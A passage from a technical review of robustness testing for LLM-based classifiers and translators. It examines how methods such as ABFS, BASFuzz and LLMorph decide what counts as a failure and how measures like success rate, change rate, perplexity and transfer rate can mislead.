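| CometKiwi | Source and output, using a network trained on human ratings | No |
| Model as judge | Whatever the judge's instruction specifies | Optional |

The largest recent comparison is *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), which compared 48 automatic raters with human ratings for 16 language pairs. Large language models were best at deciding which of two translation systems was better overall. For individual segments, typically a sentence or a paragraph, the best raters were three older methods, chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1 (which also compares word vectors), which outranked the trained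 metrics that had led in recent years. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and say it needs more analysis.

A search for failing inputs depends on scores for individual outputs, so the result for segments matters more here. It gives some support to comparing outputs with a reference, though BLEU was not among the top three. The same report also found that systems could improve machine translations by correcting them, but the improved versions were often further from the human reference than the originals, which is evidence against relying on a reference too heavily.

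*North Small Translate* (2026), a report from the AI company Cohere, reaches a different conclusion about segments. On 24,000 translated segments in 10 languages, model judges agreed with people more often than did the trained metric xCOMET or spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts sequences of word pieces instead of whole words. Cohere used its own unpublished ratings and may have tested different judges and easier texts. Its judge rated fluency and accuracy separately, then averaged the two. A tester could use the accuracy rating alone, so that a clumsy but correct translation would not count as a failure.

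LLM judges can also be better at comparing whole systems than at judging single answers when the output is another kind of free text. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of published work, covers summaries as well as translations. In some of the studies it lists, judges ranked whole systems well but had only low to moderate agreement with people on individual outputs. In others, the researchers never checked the judge against people.

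Searches also produce kinds of output that automatic raters handle badly. Lavie and colleagues report that raters can be unstable on poor or unusual translations and can give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source. A search for low scores would miss such highly rated failures. Using a second rater to confirm failures helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that trained metrics often agree closely with one another, and that developers may have used model judges to improve the systems under test. It concludes that human evaluation "remains indispensable".

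A rater that needs no reference suits joint tests because it can compare the output with the changed source. If the test changes the German word for "vehicle" to the word for "car", the rater can accept "car" in the translation. A company can also use such a rater to test on its customers' texts, which usually have no reference translations.

On Phi-4, BASFuzz needed 149 to 287 queries per failing case. Having a model judge score every output would roughly double that number, while having it check only the original and final translations would add two queries.

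## When a changed answer counts as a failure

A person chooses a reference label after reading a specific text. When a robustness tester changes that text, nobody has established the correct answer for the new version, and the tester usually assumes it is the same. If that assumption is wrong for a particular case, the tester may record a failure even though the software answered the changed text correctly.

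In software testing, an oracle is a way to decide whether an output is correct, and the difficulty of deciding is called the oracle problem. A calculator's output is easy to check because a second program can repeat the sum. For a news classifier, the most reliable oracle is a person who reads the text. But ABFS makes hundreds of queries for each failing case, too many for people to read, so testers use rules that a program can apply.

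### Three rules for calling a failure

Under the changed-output rule, a test fails if the model's answer to the changed input, f(I′), differs from its answer to the original input, f(I). Under the reference-label rule, it fails if f(I′) differs from the original item's label, y.

Metamorphic testing uses a stated relation between inputs and outputs. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, define a metamorphic relation as a property that must hold if the software is correct. It has two halves:

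if Rᵢₙ(I, I′), then Rₒᵤₜ(f(I), f(I′))

Rᵢₙ describes how the inputs differ, for example by a synonym, and Rₒᵤₜ describes how the outputs should compare. A test fails if Rᵢₙ holds and Rₒᵤₜ does not. Swapping in a synonym should usually leave the output the same, so a changed output counts as a failure. Swapping in an antonym should often change the output.

The table shows the three rules applied to an invented review, "an excellent film", with the reference label "positive". The relation for replacing "excellent" with "superb" requires the same label, and the one for replacing it with "terrible" requires a different label.

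| "excellent" becomes | Original answer | New answer | Changed-output rule | Reference-label rule | Metamorphic relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | positive | negative | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| superb | negative | positive | Failure | Pass | Failure |
| superb | negative | negative | Pass | Failure | Pass |
| terrible | positive | negative | Failure | Failure | Pass |
| terrible | positive | positive | Pass | Pass | Failure |

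If the model gives the wrong answer for both "excellent" and "superb", only the reference label exposes the mistake. Only the metamorphic relation gives the right verdict when "excellent" becomes "terrible", because the other two rules don't account for the kind of change the tester made.

Xiao and colleagues mix the first two rules in the ABFS paper. They define the search problem as finding changes that alter the model's output, but give each test case the original item's label as its expected result. In their AORTA experiments, the two rules always agree because they skip items that the model initially got wrong. Both rules would still report a failure if a change to the text made a different label correct and the model gave that label.

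### Changes that alter the correct answer

The ABFS paper's opening example, the change from "boosting" to "dampening" described earlier, has this problem. The news item reports that stock markets rose. After the change, OpenAI's o1-preview switched from positive with 95% confidence to negative with 70%. Xiao and colleagues call this a misclassification that could lead investors to sell unnecessarily. But the new text reports rising prices and falling optimism, so even the lower confidence suits the mixed news, and the model would pass a test based on an antonym relation.

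Xiao and colleagues partly acknowledge the difficulty when they write that the techniques in the illustration, which they list as deleted characters, special symbols and synonyms, contradict the aim of testing small changes that keep the meaning. They do not mention that "dampening" is an antonym. ABFS takes its replacements from WordNet's synonyms, so it should seldom make this swap itself.

In the AORTA illustration, Xiao and colleagues state that replacing "want" with "hope" and "debates" with "discussions" does not change the meaning. The words in each pair are close in meaning, but the model's task is to judge tone. Someone who hopes for an outcome can sound more optimistic than someone who wants it, and discussions sound calmer than debates, so both replacements make the text sound more positive. That might justify less confidence in "negative", but hardly a switch to 96% positive,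 so this is probably a real failure. A tester could check this by asking several people to label the new text without showing them the old one.

A search may favour such shifts in tone because it keeps replacements that lower the model's confidence in the old label, and a replacement that really makes the text less negative will do this. Suppose 2% of the available replacements change the correct label, and the model responds correctly to all of them. Another 0.5% keep the correct label but mislead the model. In a random sample, 98% of replacements would keep the correct label, but among those that change the model's answer, 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 80% would be invalid. Testers therefore need to check the reported failures, because a check of randomly chosen replacements can look excellent even when most of those failures are false.

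Whether a word can safely be replaced with a broader or narrower term depends on the task. Changing "Anna bought a car" to "Anna bought a vehicle" should not affect the sentence's sentiment. But if the software has to answer "Did Anna buy a car?" from the sentence, the change makes the correct answer "unknown" instead of "yes". The BASFuzz translation tests do not account for such changes.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) includes a more careful rule in its catalogue for relation extraction, in which the software names the relationship between two things in a text. If the tester replaces one of them with a broader term, the answer should be the same relationship or a broader one. For instance, "city of birth" could become "place of birth" when "France" replaces "Lyon". A program that only checks whether two answers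 are identical would report this change as a failure.

A changed instruction can alter the task for every item. Suppose the financial-news classifier described earlier has to judge news from the point of view of "stakeholders" instead of "investors". Job cuts that raise profits may be good news for investors, but stakeholders include the employees. The old labels reflect the investors' point of view, so they no longer show whether the model is right. If all items share one changed instruction, a person can read it before the tester runs it on thousands of items. ABFS may produce a different changed instruction for each item, so reading one may not be enough.

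A joint test is valid only if both changes preserve the correct answer. If 90% of instruction changes and 90% of item changes do so, and the two are independent, only 81% of combinations are valid. A joint search can therefore produce more false failures than a search over either part alone, even with the same source of synonyms.

### A large test of metamorphic relations

Cho and colleagues studied how metamorphic relations work on language models. They reviewed 1,024 papers and found 44 that defined such relations for language tasks. They collected 191 relations and implemented 36, then tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama-3.1-70B and Hermes 2, an open variant of Mixtral. For each of four tasks, they sampled 1,000 items and applied the relations that suited that task.

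The paper's main text reports 561,267 tests and its conclusion reports 561,297, but its results tables add up to 549,548. The outputs broke the relation in 18% of the tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, 14%, followed by Llama-3.1-70B with 18% and Hermes 2 with 21%. By task, the rate was 12% for answering questions from a passage, 17% for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, 25% for scoring sentiment and 32% for relation extraction. Rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The table shows some of the general relations.

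| Change | Expected answer | Relation broken |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Same | 10% |
| Extra spaces | Same | 12% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Synonyms | Same | 19% |
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | Same | 21% |
| Antonyms | Different | 27% |
| Added negation | Different | 27% |
| Removed keywords | Different | 39% |

These rates depend partly on the form of the answer. Zheng and colleagues expect "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" to receive the same label (positive, neutral or negative). But Cho and colleagues had the models give sentiment as a number, and treated two scores as equal if they differed by no more than 0.1. A correct model might well score "excellent" higher than "good", so a relation that is sound for three labels can be unsound for a fine scale.

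*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes the program behind these experiments. The user supplies a model, a task instruction, a list of unlabelled texts and the relations to test. LLMorph makes simple changes, such as extra spaces, with ordinary code and uses a language model for harder ones, such as paraphrases. It sends the original and changed texts to the model under test, compares the answers and records whether each pair satisfies the relation.

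In one example, the passage describes a cirque as the area in which a glacier forms. The question is which features glaciers form, and the model must use only the passage and write "unknown" if it can't answer. GPT-4o answered "unknown" at first, and "cirque" after LLMorph added spaces. The relation shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Under that instruction, "unknown" is correct because the passage does not mention that glaciers form cirques. Cho and colleagues also consider "unknown" correct, but their reason is that glaciers do not form cirques, which is false because glaciers form them by eroding rock.

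If a test item has two parts, such as a passage and a question, LLMorph can change each part alone and then both jointly. But Cho and colleagues kept the instruction the same for the original and changed inputs, since they regard changes to the instruction as a separate topic. Their results therefore do not show how often relations give false alarms when the instruction changes too.

The researchers also compared the relations with reference labels. The percentages below are shares of all tests, averaged over the breakdowns by relation, task and model. They add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

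| | Relation held | Relation broken |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer matched the label | 53% | 11% |
| Original answer did not match the label | 27% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, and the outputs broke the relation in only roughly a quarter of those (10% of all tests). Usually the model gave an equally wrong answer to the changed text. A model can therefore have a low violation rate and still be inaccurate.

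Cho and colleagues describe the 11% in the top right as failures that traditional testing missed. The 11% is a share of all tests, not of failures, and some of these violations were false alarms. Checking against the labels also could not catch them, because the researchers compared only the original answer with the label. For relations that expect the same answer, comparing the new answer with the old label, as AORTA does, would generally find the same cases. The stronger argument for metamorphic relations is that they need no labels, so a company can use them on its customers' messages.

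### False alarms

Zheng and colleagues define a broken relation as a sign of a fault, because correct software must satisfy the relation. This works well in arithmetic, where a program that squares numbers must give the same result for x and −x, and a computer can change the sign exactly. It is less reliable for language, because the testing program may choose a poor synonym or fail to recognise that two answers mean the same thing. Zheng and colleagues do add that a violation may need further analysis.

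Cho and colleagues checked by hand whether 967 violations were real faults. They randomly sampled up to three violations for each combination of model, task and relation. Three of the researchers split the sample and judged each case from the original and changed texts, both answers and the relation. They confirmed 62% of the violations as faults, so 38% were false alarms. The paper's introduction gives the sample size as 937, and the researchers do not report how often two judges agreed on the same case.

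The 62% figure weights each combination equally, regardless of how many violations it produced. Suppose one relation produces 900 violations, of which 30% are real, and another produces 100, of which 90% are real. Sampling equally from both would give an estimate of 60% real, but the true share is (270 + 90) / 1,000 = 36%. For the same reason, multiplying the overall violation rate of 18% by 62% gives only a rough estimate of the real fault rate, about 11%. The LLMorph paper reports that false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task.

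Cho and colleagues consider their false-alarm rate comparable to those in earlier metamorphic studies of language software. Their average rate is above the full range reported for 11 of the 15 studies they list, although those studies covered other tasks and may have sampled differently.

The most common cause was the change itself. In one case, a program changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", so a reader would have to guess the word. The opposite problem arises when the relation requires a different answer but the change is too slight to justify one. For instance, replacing a word with its antonym in an irrelevant sentence of a passage need not affect the answer.

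Other false alarms came from comparing the answers. For free text, LLMorph calculates the cosine similarity between vectors of the two answers. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because this method did not match "unknown" with a phrase that meant the same thing. In relation extraction, 24% arose because more than one answer was correct, such as "son" and "successor" for the relationship between Charles I and Charles II.

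The similarity thresholds may add to the problem. By default, two answers count as the same if their similarity is 0.8 or above and as different if it is 0.4 or below. As described, a pair with a similarity of 0.6 would break both a relation that expects the same answer and one that expects a different answer. A third verdict of "unclear" for scores between the thresholds would let testers review these pairs separately.

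Repeating the queries removes some false alarms but not others. Cho and colleagues reran the tests behind all 99,099 violations nine more times. Only 28% of the violations occurred in all ten runs, 62% occurred in at least six, and the other 38% occurred in five or fewer. The researchers still conclude that random variation is not a major concern. They did not rerun the tests that had passed, so the number of failures missed by chance is unknown.

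Among the violations checked by hand, 21% of the real faults occurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad change to the input. This makes sense because a model that responds correctly to a change in meaning will do so every time. Keeping only violations that occur in every run would therefore retain a larger share of these false alarms than of the real faults. It would, however, remove most false alarms caused by poor output comparisons, since at most 11% of those occurred in all ten runs.

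### How many failures survive a stricter check

In the AORTA paper, Xiao and colleagues attribute false alarms to changes that keep the meaning but damage the grammar, so they address them mainly by counting grammatical errors with an automatic checker. ABS averaged 5.9 errors per test case, compared with 8.7 for StressTest. A change from "boosting" to "dampening" is grammatical, so this count cannot detect it, and neither can perplexity, their measure of how natural the text is. Xiao and colleagues prefer such measures to human ratings because other researchers can verify them more easily, but neither measure establishes the correct label.

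In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues examined two synonym-based methods for testing classifiers, one of which was TextFooler. The changed texts often lost the original meaning, and 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. When the researchers used human judgments to set stricter similarity limits and added a stricter grammar check, the methods' success rates fell by more than 70 percentage points.

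Stricter limits also exclude some harmless replacements, and a search with fewer choices finds fewer failures of any kind, so that drop does not mean that more than 70% of the tested items had invalid failures. In the study by Jin and colleagues, people gave TextFooler's original and changed film reviews the same label 92% of the time. The two results need not conflict, because a text can keep its label while losing part of its meaning, as when a review calls a film "good" instead of "brilliant". That loss does not matter in a classifier test if the label stays the same, but it may change the correct output in translation or question answering.

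To correct a success rate, the tester can multiply it by the share of valid failing cases:

valid success rate = reported success rate × (1 − invalid share)

If a search finds failures for 80% of the items and 30% of the failing cases are invalid, the valid success rate is 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%. This correction can change which method looks better. A search with a reported rate of 60% and 5% invalid cases has a valid success rate of 57%, slightly above the first search's 56%.

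The true share of fragile items may be higher than 56%, because most searches stop at the first failure. If that failure is invalid, the item may still have a valid one that a longer search would find. With 1,000 items, the tester knows that 560 have a valid failure and that another 240 need further searching. Checking each failure's validity during the search, and continuing after each invalid one, would resolve this.

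People can estimate the invalid share from a random sample of the 800 failing cases. If they check 100 and reject 30, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, and the valid success rate probably lies between 49% and 63%. They should label the changed texts without seeing the originals or the model's answers, and also label some unchanged texts. If they disagree with the reference label on 5% of the unchanged texts, some of their rejections probably have nothing to do with the change.

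### Language models as filters

A second language model could check every case at low cost. Suppose it judges the 800 failing cases from the example and, using invented rates, accepts 90% of the valid ones and rejects 80% of the invalid ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 560 valid cases | 504 | 56 |
| 240 invalid cases | 48 | 192 |

The filter raises the valid share from 70% to 91% (504 of 552). It accepts failing cases for 55.2% of all items, which is close to the correct 56% only because it wrongly accepts almost as many cases as it wrongly rejects.

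The same filter would help much less if real failures were rare. Of the 312 candidate failures from *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, only 19 were real. The filter would accept about 17 of those and 59 of the 293 false ones, so more than three quarters of the accepted cases would still be false.

The filter also has no known correct answer to compare with, unlike the judge used by Hua and colleagues. If it has the same weakness as the model under test, it may accept the wrong new label and reject a real failure as a change of meaning. This is most likely when both are the same model or come from the same family. LLMorph's default settings create a related risk, because the model under test also generates the changed texts when a change requires a language model. In the 2025 experiments, Hermes 2 generated these texts for all three models, including itself, and Cho and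 colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the results.

The wording of the filter's question also matters. "Do these texts mean the same?" may make it reject a harmless shift in emphasis, while "Is the old label still correct for this text?" directly addresses the assumption behind the test. Cho and colleagues suggest ranking violations by the kind of relation and the size of the difference in the answers, so that people looking for faults to repair can read the most promising ones first. To estimate a success rate, people should instead check random samples of both the accepted and the rejected cases, because reading from the top of the ranked list can miss the filter's mistakes near the bottom.

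## What success rates and naturalness scores measure

Once testers have decided which cases count as failures, they usually sum up an experiment in a few averages. The papers on joint testing report these five:

| Measure | Definition | Items or cases it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Failing cases found ÷ items tested | Items the model first got right |
| Change rate | Average of (words replaced ÷ words in the full input) | Failing cases |
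| Perplexity | exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ, given the words before it)) | Failing cases |
| Queries per failure | Average number of queries in a search | Apparently only searches that found a failure |
| Transfer rate from model A to model B | Cases that also fail on B ÷ failing cases found on A | Failing cases from A |

Of the five measures, only the success rate counts searches that found no failure. The other four cover only the failures a method finds, and two methods rarely find failures for the same items. A method that finds only the easiest failures can therefore have the best change rate and perplexity.

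### Items the model already got wrong

In the AORTA experiments, Xiao and colleagues excluded items that the model had mislabelled before any change. The ABFS paper gives the same formula for the success rate but does not mention this exclusion. Its reported rates suggest that Xiao and colleagues excluded such items there too. If each of the three runs had used exactly 1,000 items, every run's rate would be a multiple of 0.1%, and the average, reported to three decimals, would end in 00, 33 or 67. None of the paper's 15 rates does (two of them are 98.064% and 70.772%).

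The same check works for BASFuzz, for which Xiao and colleagues averaged six runs of 1,000 sentences. Its rates of 90.335% and 89.138% for translation are also impossible if every run counted all 1,000 sentences. The researchers probably left out sentences whose original translation already counted as a failure, as GreedyFuzz's low success rates also suggest.

The choice can change the result considerably. Suppose a model correctly classifies a fraction *a* of the items, and the search finds failures for 60% of those.

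| Treatment of items that were already wrong | Formula | a = 95% | a = 80% | a = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | s | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Include them in the total, but not as failures | a × s | 57% | 48% | 36% |
| Count them as failures | 1 − a × (1 − s) | 62% | 68% | 76% |

Leaving out the items a model got wrong before the changes is the best way to measure the effect of the changes, but it hides how accurate the model was. If model A starts with 95% accuracy and has a success rate of 60%, it answers 38% of the items correctly after the search. Model B, with 60% accuracy and a success rate of 40%, answers only 36% correctly, although its lower success rate makes it look more robust. Neither the AORTA paper nor the ABFS paper includes the models' original accuracy among its measures, so readers cannot make this comparison for the five models.

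### The search and the model together

A success rate depends on both the model and the search. The table shows the rates of three older methods on AG's News.

| Model under test | CheckList | StressTest | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 33.4% | 31.8% | 37.7% |
| Llama-2-13b | 25.4% | 13.1% | 55.5% |
| Internlm2-20b | 12.1% | 8.0% | 47.6% |
| Yi-34b | 14.5% | 4.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama-2-70b | 13.0% | 9.6% | 33.6% |

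Yi-34b looks like the most robust of the five models under StressTest and the least robust under TextBugger. Mistral-7b has the highest success rate under ABS (98.1%) and the lowest under ABFS (43.4%), even though both searches replace words with WordNet synonyms. A company could therefore justify almost any ranking of these models by its choice of testing method.

A fair comparison of success rates across models requires the same search effort as well as the same search method. Effort varied with ABFS's query limit and ABS's beam width. Extra effort on models that are harder to mislead helps to find faults, but it makes the models look more alike. Suppose a standard search succeeds on 80% of items for one model and 60% for another. If a wider beam raises the second rate to 70%, the published difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10.

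Even when models are tested with the same query budget, their ranking applies only to that budget. If a search finds failures for 30% of items on model A within 100 queries and 60% within 1,000, compared with 40% and 50% on model B, then B is more fragile at 100 queries but A is more fragile at 1,000.

A success rate also counts the items with at least one failing variant, regardless of how many of their variants fail. For example, one model might have a failing variant for 80% of items, but fail on only 1 in 1,000 variants of those items. Another might have a failing variant for 40% of items, but fail on 1 in 10 variants of those items. If users chose among the variants at random, the first model would give a wrong answer 0.08% of the time and the second 4%, which is 50 times as often despite a success rate half as high. Testers who want to know what ordinary users will experience should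 therefore also measure accuracy on randomly chosen variants.

### Long instructions and the change rate

The change rate is meant to show how close a failing input is to the original. In the joint tests, Xiao and colleagues divide the number of replaced words by the length of the full input, so a long instruction lowers the rate. Replacing one word in a 20-word item gives a rate of 5%, but if a 90-word instruction precedes the item, the rate falls to 1/110, or 0.9%.

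Xiao and colleagues report an average change rate of 1.009% for ABFS. The instruction for film reviews has about 85 words. If the instructions for the other two datasets are about as long, replacing one word gives the rates in the fourth column.

| Dataset | Words per item | One word as a share of the item | One word as a share of the full input | ABFS's change rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Phrasebank | 25 | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.91% to 1.05% |
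| AG's News | 47 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.77% to 1.32% |
| MR | 20 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.93% to 1.34% |

ABFS's rate is therefore close to the lowest that any word replacement could achieve, since every failing case has at least one replaced word. This is a strength, but the 1% figure understates the changes for a reader who sees only the item. If the replaced word is in a film review, about 5% of the text that reader sees has changed.

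Dilution also distorts comparisons with earlier work. When Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on BERT, it replaced 16.7% of the words in film reviews, compared with 2.0% to 6.5% in the joint tests. The difference disappears when we count words instead, since TextFooler replaced about 3.3 words per 20-word review on BERT and about 2.1 to 6.8 words per full input in the joint tests.

BASFuzz's rates show the same effect with a short instruction. They averaged 3.7% for translation and 1.1% for classification. The translation instruction has eight words, so with a 20-word sentence to translate, replacing one word changes 1/28 of the text, or 3.6%. Both averages are consistent with little more than one replaced word.

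A limit on the change rate becomes looser in the same way. A 10% limit applied only to a 20-word review would allow two replacements. Applied to the full input of about 105 words, it would allow ten, and the search could make all ten in the review. ABFS has such a limit, but the paper does not give its value. Testers can avoid this problem by setting separate limits for the instruction and the item, much as advICL checks each demonstration separately, and by reporting the number of replaced words in each part.

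The average covers only failing cases, so a search can also score worse because it finds more of them. On AG's News with Mistral-7b, ABS had a change rate of 9.1% and ABFS 0.8%, but ABS found failures for more than twice as many items. Some of the extra items may have failed only after many replacements. Comparing the two searches on items where both found a failure would separate this effect from a tendency to change more words than necessary.

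### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 50 means that, on average, the model finds each word about as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 equally likely words. Testers treat a low value as a sign of natural text. (Strictly, the formula counts tokens, but whole words make the arithmetic easier to follow.)

The formula averages over all n words, so a long instruction dilutes perplexity as well. If a replacement lowers the log probability of the text by Δ, the perplexity rises by a factor of exp(Δ/n). Take a synonym that is 150 times less likely than the original word, which gives a Δ of about 5, and a text with a perplexity of 50:

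| Text | n | Perplexity after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Item alone | 20 | 64 |
| Item with a 90-word instruction | 110 | 52 |

The second figure looks harmless, although the reader sees the same odd word. Because averaging over a long input dilutes the effect of each odd word, small differences in perplexity between methods can also matter. ABFS's average perplexity was 49.5, compared with 57.7 for PWWS. With full inputs of about 115 words, this gap corresponds to three or four such unlikely words. ABFS's failing inputs were therefore probably more fluent overall, partly because ABFS replaced fewer words.

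Even without dilution, predictable text can be unnatural. StressTest, which adds phrases such as "and true is true", had an average perplexity of 56.7, slightly better than PWWS, although it changed a larger share of the words in 14 of the 15 settings. A language model can easily predict a stock phrase even when it looks strange in a film review.

In another odd result from the ABFS experiments, random insertions, deletions and replacements of words produced lower perplexity than synonyms did, at 46.5 against 49.5 on financial sentences and 47.3 against 50.5 on film reviews. Random edits are surely no more natural than synonyms, but they succeeded on only 11.2% of the financial sentences and 1.5% of the reviews, so the averages for the two kinds of change cover very different items. Xiao and colleagues do not give the perplexity of the original inputs, so a reader cannot tell how much of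 a score comes from the changes and how much from the texts themselves.

A tester could measure naturalness better by computing the perplexity of the item alone before and after the change, using the same language model, and reporting the ratio. Neither paper's definition specifies which model supplies the probabilities, and two models can give quite different perplexities for the same text.

### False failures from random variation

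A language model's answers can vary from run to run because most products choose each token at random, weighted by its probability. Developers can turn off this randomness, but small differences in how the hardware groups and rounds its calculations may still change an answer. Cho and colleagues found that only 28% of the broken relations in their tests recurred in all ten runs.

Random variation does more harm in a search than in an ordinary accuracy test, because a search keeps the worst result. Suppose the synonyms have no effect, and a model's written confidence in the correct label of a film review averages 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs. The answer flips when the confidence falls below 0.50. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a single query gives a wrong answer only 0.6% of the time. But the chance of at least one wrong answer is 46% in 100 queries and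 92% in 400, which is roughly how many queries ABFS needed per failing case on Llama-2-13b. The lowest of 400 scores will typically be about 0.46. The tester would report a failure and attribute it to whichever synonym was in the text at the time.

For an item with an average confidence of 0.90 and the same variation, a false failure would be extremely rare. False failures therefore occur mainly on items that are difficult for the model, which are also the items where a real perturbation is most likely to work.

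Rerunning the failing input exposes the mistake. In the example, the new scores would average 0.70 again, and the chance of at least three wrong answers in five reruns is about 2 in a million.

Testers also need a control without any changes. They can send the original input as many times as the search sends changed ones and record how often at least one answer is wrong. In the example, this control would also "find" failures for 92% of such items, which shows that the synonyms contributed nothing. If the search has a success rate of s, the control has a rate of c, and the two kinds of failure are independent, then

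share of items with a real failure = (s − c) / (1 − c)

With a success rate of 60% and a control rate of 10%, the corrected rate is 56%. Running the control on 100 randomly chosen items, with 400 queries each, takes 40,000 queries.

A majority vote over reruns can miss faults that occur only some of the time. If a changed input gives the wrong answer in 6 of 20 runs and the original in none of 20, the change has probably made the software less reliable, even though most answers are still right. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 1 time in 50. For a product that handles thousands of messages, a 30% error rate on some wording is a serious defect, so testers should report how often each case fails.

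Xiao and colleagues ran each ABS and ABFS experiment three times and averaged the results, but averaging does not remove false failures that random variation produces in every run. For BASFuzz, they used six runs and added a Mann-Whitney U-test, which checks whether one method's results tend to be higher than another's. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.002 with six runs of each method and 0.10 with three, so the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05 for ABS or ABFS. Because the test only compares methods' results, a method could easily get a significant result by finding more false failures.

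ABS reached a success rate of 98.1% on news items with Mistral-7b. The unstable confidence scores that Xiao and colleagues noticed on smaller models might help explain this, but ABFS sent many queries to the same model and reached only 43.4%. Rerunning the failing inputs from both searches would show how many were real failures.

### Transfer between models

The transfer rate measures how many of one model's failing cases also fail on another. Xiao and colleagues measured it between the two Llama-2 models in both directions. The ABS figures below come from the AORTA paper, and the rest come from the ABFS paper.

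| Dataset and direction | PWWS | TextBugger | TextFooler | ABS | ABFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Phrasebank, 13b to 70b | 72.0% | 74.5% | 71.9% | 75.6% | 66.8% |
| Financial Phrasebank, 70b to 13b | 82.1% | 81.4% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| AG's News, 13b to 70b | 56.2% | 57.7% | 47.3% | 58.0% | 82.4% |
| AG's News, 70b to 13b | 84.0% | 85.4% | 82.6% | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| MR, 13b to 70b | 51.6% | 41.7% | 34.0% | 52.4% | 61.0% |
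| MR, 70b to 13b | 75.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% | 82.3% | 76.8% |

ABFS had a higher transfer rate than its three baselines (PWWS, TextBugger and TextFooler) in five of the six rows. The exception was financial sentences transferred from 13b to 70b, where it was below all three. Its clearest lead was on news items, also from 13b to 70b, where it was about 24 points above ABS, the next best method.

Each method's transfer rate is calculated from its own failing cases, so the rates have different denominators. For a tester who wants a reusable set of cases, the number that transfer may matter more. Multiplying each transfer rate by the method's success rate on Llama-2-13b gives about 64 transferred cases per 100 financial sentences for ABFS, 61 for PWWS, 57 for TextFooler and 54 for TextBugger. By this measure, ABFS beats its baselines even in its worst row, though ABS does better, with 73.

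Every method had a higher transfer rate from the larger model to the smaller one than in the reverse direction. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a larger model of the same design may be more robust, but the direct searches don't consistently support this. On financial sentences, four of the five older methods found more failures on Llama-2-70b than on Llama-2-13b. TextFooler's success rate, for example, was 88.9% on the larger model and 79.4% on the smaller one.

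The smaller model may simply make more mistakes on the original texts. As with BASFuzz's transfer tests, neither paper reports checking for this, so testers should calculate the transfer rate only for items the second model gets right before any change.

### The age of the tested models

The ABS and ABFS experiments used five models released between July 2023 and January 2024: the chat versions of Llama-2-13b, Llama-2-70b, Yi-34b and Internlm2-20b, and version 0.2 of Mistral-7b. For BASFuzz, Xiao and colleagues used newer models, released between April and December 2024: Llama-3-70B, Yi-1.5-34B, version 0.3 of Mistral-7B, InternLM2.5-20B and Phi-4.

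The classification experiments use TextFooler, PWWS, ABS and ABFS on both groups of models, with the same three datasets. The table shows the average success rates for three of the four methods.

| Search | Models from 2023 and January 2024 | Models from April to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.5% | 67.9% |
| ABS | 81.5% | 73.3% |
| ABFS | 74.1% | 71.2% |

The newer models were not clearly more robust. ABS and ABFS found fewer failures on them, while TextFooler found slightly more. Without its unusual result for news items with Mistral-7b, ABS would average 80.3% on the older models, so that result accounts for little of ABS's drop on the newer ones. The two groups also differ in more than age, since Phi-4 replaced Llama-2-13b and the researchers may have changed the search settings.

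The oldest and newest of these ten models are less than a year and a half apart, which is too short a period to predict how the same searches would do on the models of 2026. The Brittlebench results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 cannot be added to the table above because they are average losses from preset kinds of change. A developer who uses a newer model would need to run the search on that model and control for random variation.

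## Testing a complete application and repairing what fails

The AORTA, ABFS and BASFuzz experiments all test a language model with a fixed instruction, a combination that Xiao and colleagues call software. They justify the term in the BASFuzz paper by arguing that most LLM-based software calls a model directly, so the model's robustness limits the software's.

That is reasonable for a product that only passes on the model's answer. Many products have other parts that change what the model receives or what the user sees, and each can hide or cause a failure. The examples below are invented.

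| Part | Hides a failure | Creates a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Finds the right document despite a typo | Fetches a different document after a synonym swap |
| Parser | Accepts "unfavourable" for "negative" | Rejects a correct answer because of an extra comma |
| Filter | Blocks an unsafe answer | Blocks a harmless request because of one word |
| Retry | Repeats a call that returned nothing | Places the same order twice |

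The limit is not firm either. If a model classifies a difficult message correctly 80% of the time, a product that queries it three times and takes the majority answer is right 89.6% of the time, if the errors are independent. But a request that goes through five steps, each of which works 98% of the time, succeeds only about 90% of the time.

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) defines an application as a software system that uses a language model to process and produce free or loosely structured text. A language model on its own fits this definition, and one of the paper's case studies tests such models. In practice, it matters whether results for a model predict how a product built on it will behave.

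### Building requests from features

ABFS starts with an existing text and replaces words. STELLAR instead builds each request from a list of features and uses an evolutionary algorithm to look for harmful combinations. For an in-car system that recommends venues, the features fall into three groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Style | Politeness, slang, indirectness |
| Content | Type of venue, cuisine, price, rating, parking, payment |
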